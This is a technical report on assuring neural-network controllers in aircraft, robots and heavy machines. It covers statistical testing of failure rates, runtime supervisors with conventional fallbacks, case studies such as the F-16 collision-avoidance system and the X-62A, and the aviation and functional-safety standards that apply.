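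Conditions in use may also differ from those in the test. Karg and colleagues tested the kite controller with the 4-metre margin under three other distributions of wind and starting conditions. It failed one, one and three times in 1,388 runs, so it would have passed under all three. If no condition is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate can be at most five times as high. No such limit exists for conditions that the test left out. With one-step prediction, the path-following robot of Jäger and colleagues passed every run in the ideal model but strayed far from its path in reality. Model error can have smaller effects too. On the real power tool, Benazet and colleagues measured a spring angle of 0.16 radians at impact instead of the intended 0.2, probably because the model was slightly wrong.

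*Rare conditions* need separate tests. Suppose a certain gust occurs in one run in 10,000 and always causes a crash. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 ordinary runs never include it. The claim of a failure rate below 0.1% is still true, but the 0.01% rate caused by the gust may be far too high. If a controller instead completes 300 separate runs with the gust without failing, its failure rate under the gust is below 1% at 95% confidence, so the gust causes a failure in fewer than one run in a million overall. This works only if someone has thought of the condition and knows how often it occurs. A deliberate search for failures, like that of Niloy and colleagues, can find conditions nobody thought of, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

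Retraining creates a new controller, so the old runs are no longer evidence about the one in use. To support the 0.1% claim for four versions tested together, each version needs only 4,380 clean runs on the same conditions, compared with 2,995 for one version tested alone. But the developer has to finish all four versions before sampling the test conditions. A network retrained on failures from the test needs a fresh sample.

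A supervisor changes which states the network has to handle. Karg and colleagues' networks that were trained on optimal runs had a mean squared error of 0.0087 on such runs and 0.21 over all permitted states, about 24 times as much. If a baseline controller hands control back to the network far from the usual path, the network may perform much worse than its test results suggest. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* likewise notes that a tube's guarantee applies only to the controller that produced the data. The engineer should test the network and the supervisor together, with the thresholds and delays they will have in use, and repeat the test if any of these change.

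### When a test of the whole loop is more useful than a proof

A test on the real machine includes gear play, sensor noise, computing delays and the supervisor's handovers, which an idealised model often leaves out. If a few failures per thousand runs are acceptable and the runs are short and cheap, an engineer learns more from 3,000 failure-free runs of the complete loop than from a proof that a simplified model converges to a point. A warehouse robot that stops harmlessly when it fails is a good candidate for this kind of testing.

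A proof is more useful than test runs when the acceptable failure rate is far too low to confirm by testing, or when the network may behave in ways the tests never produced. The containment guarantee for the example plant holds for every network, while test runs with one network are no evidence about a faulty replacement.

Testing can also complement a proof by checking its assumptions on the real machine. Suppose 3,000 runs of the example plant never violate the limits assumed for its growth factor, disturbance and handover delay. Then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of runs break an assumption, and the containment guarantee holds in all the others. This result still applies after retraining if the new network does not make violations more likely, for example by driving the machine into states where the model is less accurate.

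## What is relied on in aircraft, vehicles and heavy machines?

Supervisors already protect fighter aircraft in service, and engineers have tested them with learned controllers in flight and on heavy machinery. No published Lyapunov proof covers the loop while a network is in control in any of the cases below. Engineers rely on a few monitored quantities, a fallback that works without the network, and tests.

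### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in autumn 2014, supervises a human pilot. It predicts the flight path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain, and takes over only when a crash is imminent. It then performs a fixed fallback manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up.

The system saved the unconscious student pilot in May 2016 after every other safeguard had failed. Hobbs and colleagues report that the cockpit gave two warnings and the instructor called three times over the radio. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been losing more than 900 feet per second on average, and at that rate it would have hit the ground in about three seconds. A supervisor that acts this late rarely disturbs a competent pilot, but it can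 tolerate very little delay.

This rescue is strong evidence that the system works in a real aircraft emergency, but one case cannot establish a failure rate. The protection covers only one hazard, and its fallback can be simple because the sky above an aircraft is usually clear. A car in traffic, by contrast, has no direction that is almost always safe, and even braking can cause a collision.

### Learned agents in fighter aircraft

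The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team went from installing learned agents to flying dogfights against a crewed F-16 in less than a year. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent at any time. They never had to during the dogfights, according to The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024). The aircraft also has a *safety trip*, which automatically disconnects the agent when the aircraft exceeds preset limits. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits this system with speeding up the tests, because the team can update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours.

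Testing continued in 2026:

- In April, agents used data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights, as reported by D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*.
- In a parallel programme, the Air Force Test Center tested improved safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user.
- In July, the US defence research agency DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch.

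These flights show that learned agents can control a fighter under supervision, but they are too few to show that failures are rare. Even if the agents completed every intercept they attempted, 27 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 11%, at 95% confidence. The agents were also updated rapidly, so earlier flights provide limited evidence about the current agent. The final safeguard is a test pilot in the cockpit, so an uncrewed aircraft would need an automatic fallback for every situation where the pilot would have stepped in.

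### A network that finds the runway centreline

NASA researchers studied an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway at low speed. A network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple controller with fixed gains then uses these estimates to steer. Because the network only supplies measurements, its errors affect the control loop in the same way as errors from a faulty sensor.

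*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) maps the conditions under which the system is safe by running it in a flight simulator. A tool fits a statistical model to the completed runs and uses it to choose the next one, favoring conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Each run takes about three minutes, so 3,000 random runs would take 150 hours. Choosing runs this way finds the boundary sooner than random sampling, but the proportion of runs that fail does not estimate the failure rate in use.

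Of the two networks compared, one had a small bias on one side of the centreline. The other did better there but made large errors far out on the opposite side. Both steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated their errors. Tested on its own, the second network would have looked worse than it performed in the control loop.

The supervisor uses the resulting map, checks signals against rules for how they may change over time, and activates whichever network is more reliable in the current conditions. If neither network meets the requirements, a conventional fallback takes over. Further rules prevent rapid switching, and the supervisor can phase one component out gradually to avoid a jolt.

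He and Schumann regard the supervisor's approval of a network as assured, even though the network itself is not. But this approval depends on a map made in a simulator. If glare or worn paint affects the real camera in ways the simulator does not reproduce, the supervisor may choose the wrong network. The supervisor also lacks the aircraft's true position, so it must evaluate the network using other signals, such as those from the navigation system. A containment proof would need a limit on the camera network's errors, like the one Lin and colleagues used for a similar taxiing aircraft.

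### Two Simplex supervisors on real hardware

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes supervisors built for a Furuta pendulum and a small rover. In both systems, the network and the supervisor share a processor, but software called a *hypervisor* isolates them in separate virtual machines. A crash or cyberattack on the network's side should therefore not reach the supervisor.

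**The pendulum** has four state variables, and its baseline is a linear controller. The ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1 is an estimate of the states from which the baseline can recover. The supervisor computes xᵀPx, switches to the baseline when the value reaches 1, and switches back to the network once the value has fallen below 0.1. It also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. In a test, a strong push drove the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control. The baseline took over and steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

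Nesti and colleagues checked the ellipsoid by sampling states on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The baseline recovered from every state they sampled, though they point out that sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

The supervisor also reacts to the present state, whereas a guarantee requires it to predict the state one step ahead. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this and say they left the prediction out because timing was tight and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region. The omission never caused a failure in their experiments. Handing over at a lower value would have made the prediction unnecessary, without extra computing.

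Over 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange between the two sides, including the network's computation, took 3.976 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period, leaving 24 microseconds to spare. The fastest took only 0.29 milliseconds, so the average would have suggested a much larger margin.

The rover drives along a corridor while its supervisor monitors the distance to obstacles ahead and at 45 degrees to either side. The supervisor limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second in an outer zone and to 1 metre per second in a middle zone. In the inner zone, it stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. Nesti and colleagues set the speed limits by experiment, because the wheels slip on the corridor floor and a simple braking formula would be unreliable.

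In one test, the rover drove at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second and avoided a collision. In another, a cardboard box was thrown in front of the rover, which began to stop within 0.1 seconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's commands, the supervisor slowed the rover several times, and the rover still finished the course.

The side zones give weaker protection than these results suggest. Nesti and colleagues kept them small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered the small zones safe partly because the network cannot request more than 1 metre per second, but the attack removed that limit. The safety argument therefore depends on the network's behaviour, although a Simplex supervisor is supposed to keep the system safe whatever the network does.

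### A six-tonne machine with two error limits

Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, tested a supervisor on a 6,000-kilogram wheeled machine. On each side, an electric motor drives a hydraulic pump, which powers the wheels. A network converts the desired wheel speed into a motor command. The supervisor monitors the difference between the desired and the measured speed and compares it with two limits that narrow over time:

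ζ(t) = 0.02e^(−0.35t) + 0.02 and o(t) = 0.06e^(−0.03t) + 0.04,

both in metres per second, with t in seconds.

| Limit | At the start | After 82 seconds | When the error reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner, ζ | 0.04 m/s | 0.020 m/s | An adaptive controller replaces the network |
| Outer, o | 0.10 m/s | 0.045 m/s | The machine shuts down |

The first switch is latched, so the network stays off for the rest of the session even if the error becomes small again. This rules out chattering and instability from repeated switching, but a single short disturbance leaves the machine without its more accurate controller until someone resets it. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (Heydari Shahna, 2025), the thesis behind this work, justifies having two limits on the grounds that a supervisor that can only shut the machine down is too conservative.

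The adaptive controller needs no detailed model of the machine. Its command grows rapidly as the error approaches the outer limit, as in funnel control. For the time after the handover, Heydari Shahna and Mattila derive

dV/dt ≤ −μV + ℓ,

where V combines the speed error with the error of an internal estimate, and μ and ℓ are positive constants. They conclude that the whole system is exponentially stable. But because ℓ never becomes zero, the inequality proves only ultimate boundedness.

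The result is still useful. From the definition of V, the speed error eventually satisfies

|e| ≤ o √(1 − e^(−2ℓ/μ)),

apart from a margin that shrinks with time. If ℓ/μ were 0.5, for example, the long-run error would be at most 80% of the outer limit, or 0.032 metres per second. The proof assumes that the motor can deliver any command the controller requests. On the real machine it cannot, which is why the outer limit needs a shutdown rule. The proof also does not cover the time before the handover, when the network is in control.

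In the main experiment, the machine followed an S-shaped path for 180 seconds. At 82 seconds, the researchers raised the motor commands by 15%. The error passed the inner limit, the adaptive controller took over, and the machine completed the path with somewhat lower accuracy. One passage in the paper gives the switch time as 80.001 seconds, which is before the disturbance, but this is probably a misprint because other passages give about 82 seconds.

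The disturbance was large enough to make a handover almost inevitable. The left wheels were turning at about 0.15 metres per second. If speed is proportional to the motor command, a 15% increase adds about 0.023 metres per second, just over the inner limit of 0.02. The network could not correct this error because in operation it receives only the desired speed, not the measured one. For the same reason, it could have made the wheel speed wrong but not unstable. The experiment therefore tests whether the supervisor detects a disturbance and hands over smoothly, but not whether it can contain a network that destabilises the machine.

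In two other experiments, the network and the adaptive controller each drove the machine alone around a circle with a radius of 6 metres. Neither exceeded its limits, even when the researchers raised the adaptive controller's commands by 8%. No experiment triggered the supervisor's shutdown, so it remains untested on the machine.

### What do the standards require?

None of the documents below makes a Lyapunov proof a condition for using a neural controller. They differ in how much evidence they call for about the network itself.

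| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Runtime assurance for aircraft | Published in 2017, revised in 2021 |
| Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Machine learning in aviation | First issue in 2021, second in 2024; consultation on detailed requirements opened in November 2025 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Development of aviation products that use machine learning | Still in draft in 2025 |
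| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI systems | Technical report, published in 2024 |

**ASTM F3269** comes closest to accepting bounded behaviour with a verified fallback. Its 2017 title refers to methods "to safely bound flight behavior" of unmanned aircraft with complex functions, and the 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. As He and Schumann describe it, the practice treats all output from an AI component as unassured, even when the component's inputs are reliable. A separately certified monitor, made of conventional software, checks the component in flight and switches to an assured fallback when necessary, though the fallback may be less capable.

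This arrangement suits current certification practice. He and Schumann note that DO-178C, the main standard for flight software, covers traditional programs and not machine learning. A developer can apply it to the monitor and the fallback without applying it to the network. F3269 is a voluntary practice, so the regulator still decides whether to give permission to fly.

**EASA** asks for evidence about the network as well. He and Schumann list 19 objectives from its 2021 guidance that apply to the runway system. They include a safety assessment, control of the training data, an evaluation on separate test data and "quantifiable generalization guarantees", meaning numerical limits on how much worse the network may perform on new data. None mentions a Lyapunov function. Two objectives, on risk mitigation, require the applicant to decide whether the evidence about the network is sufficient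 and, if it is not, to add protection such as a monitor with a fallback. A supervisor can therefore make up for gaps in the evidence, but the applicant still has to examine the network.

The first issue of the guidance covered only systems that assist a person. The second added systems in which people and AI share tasks. Neither is law, but the November 2025 consultation was a step towards formal requirements.

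**ARP6983** is the planned aerospace standard for machine learning. SAE and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, are writing it together, and EUROCAE publishes it as ED-324. It covers how a company develops and documents a product that uses machine learning. No applicant had to comply with it while it was a draft.

For heavy machines, Heydari Shahna and Mattila base their design on Section 10 of **ISO/IEC TR 5469**, which they say describes monitoring functions that detect unsafe behaviour by an AI component and then activate a conventional stabilising controller. A technical report of this kind sets no requirements, so following it does not certify a machine. The thesis says that more work is needed to reach the level required for certification.

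Other rules can still require evidence of stability. A fallback that flies an aircraft must meet any gain and phase margins that apply to that aircraft's flight controls. Engineers can usually calculate these margins for a conventional fallback.

### Does a supervisor reduce the work or move it?

Hobbs and colleagues argue that a supervisor makes safety easier to verify because it has to account only for the safety limits, while the main controller also has to fly the mission, save fuel and respond quickly. The X-62A's rapid updates show the value of not having to repeat this verification for every new network.

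The same authors say that a supervisor should add to confidence in the main controller and not replace it. How reliable the supervisor must be depends on how often the main controller needs rescuing. Hobbs and colleagues cite a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one failure in a billion flight hours, as the threshold for "extremely improbable" failures in commercial aviation. If a network needs rescuing once every 100 hours, the supervisor can fail in at most one rescue in 10 million to meet that threshold. If the network needs rescuing only once every 10,000 hours, the supervisor can fail in one rescue in 100,000. The better network thus raises the acceptable failure rate per rescue by a factor of 100, even though the containment proof doesn't depend on the network.

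The calculation assumes that whatever causes the network to fail does not also make the supervisor fail. Shared sensors can break this assumption. The rover's network and supervisor use the same laser scanner to measure distances. If the scanner fails to detect a glass door, the network steers the rover towards it and the supervisor does not stop it. The hypervisor protects against faulty software but not against a faulty measurement that reaches both the network and the supervisor.

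On the heavy machine, a sensor fault could even make the handover harmful. Suppose the measured speed on one side becomes 0.03 metres per second too low while the machine is driving correctly. The apparent error exceeds 0.02, so the supervisor switches the network off. The adaptive controller then uses the same faulty measurement and speeds up the wheels on that side until the reading matches the target speed. The wheels now turn about 0.03 metres per second too fast, but the supervisor detects almost no error. The network would have kept driving correctly because it does not use the measured speed.

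The guarantee covers only the quantity being monitored. The machine's sensors measure wheel speed, not speed over the ground. On ice, the wheel speed can match the target perfectly while the machine slides sideways. The guarantee still holds, but an operator would probably have expected the supervisor to prevent the slide.

A supervisor also requires engineering work. Nesti and colleagues report that the hypervisor needed specialist knowledge, that they had to divide the sensors and ports between the two sides, and that dividing the rover's hardware took several attempts. The safety functions needed one processor core for the pendulum and two for the rover. Most of this work is conventional engineering with established methods, which is an advantage over trying to verify a large network, but any comparison of the two approaches should include the effort it takes.

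Each view is right for some hazards. A supervisor is a good place to concentrate the assurance work when a few reliable measurements reveal the danger and a simple action removes it, as when an F-16 is about to hit the ground. If the supervisor must recognise the danger from camera images, it may need a learned component itself, which gives the engineer a second network to assure. The runway system partly avoids this by comparing the camera network's output with the navigation system's. The navigation system can also fail, but worn paint that causes an error in the camera network is unlikely to affect it.
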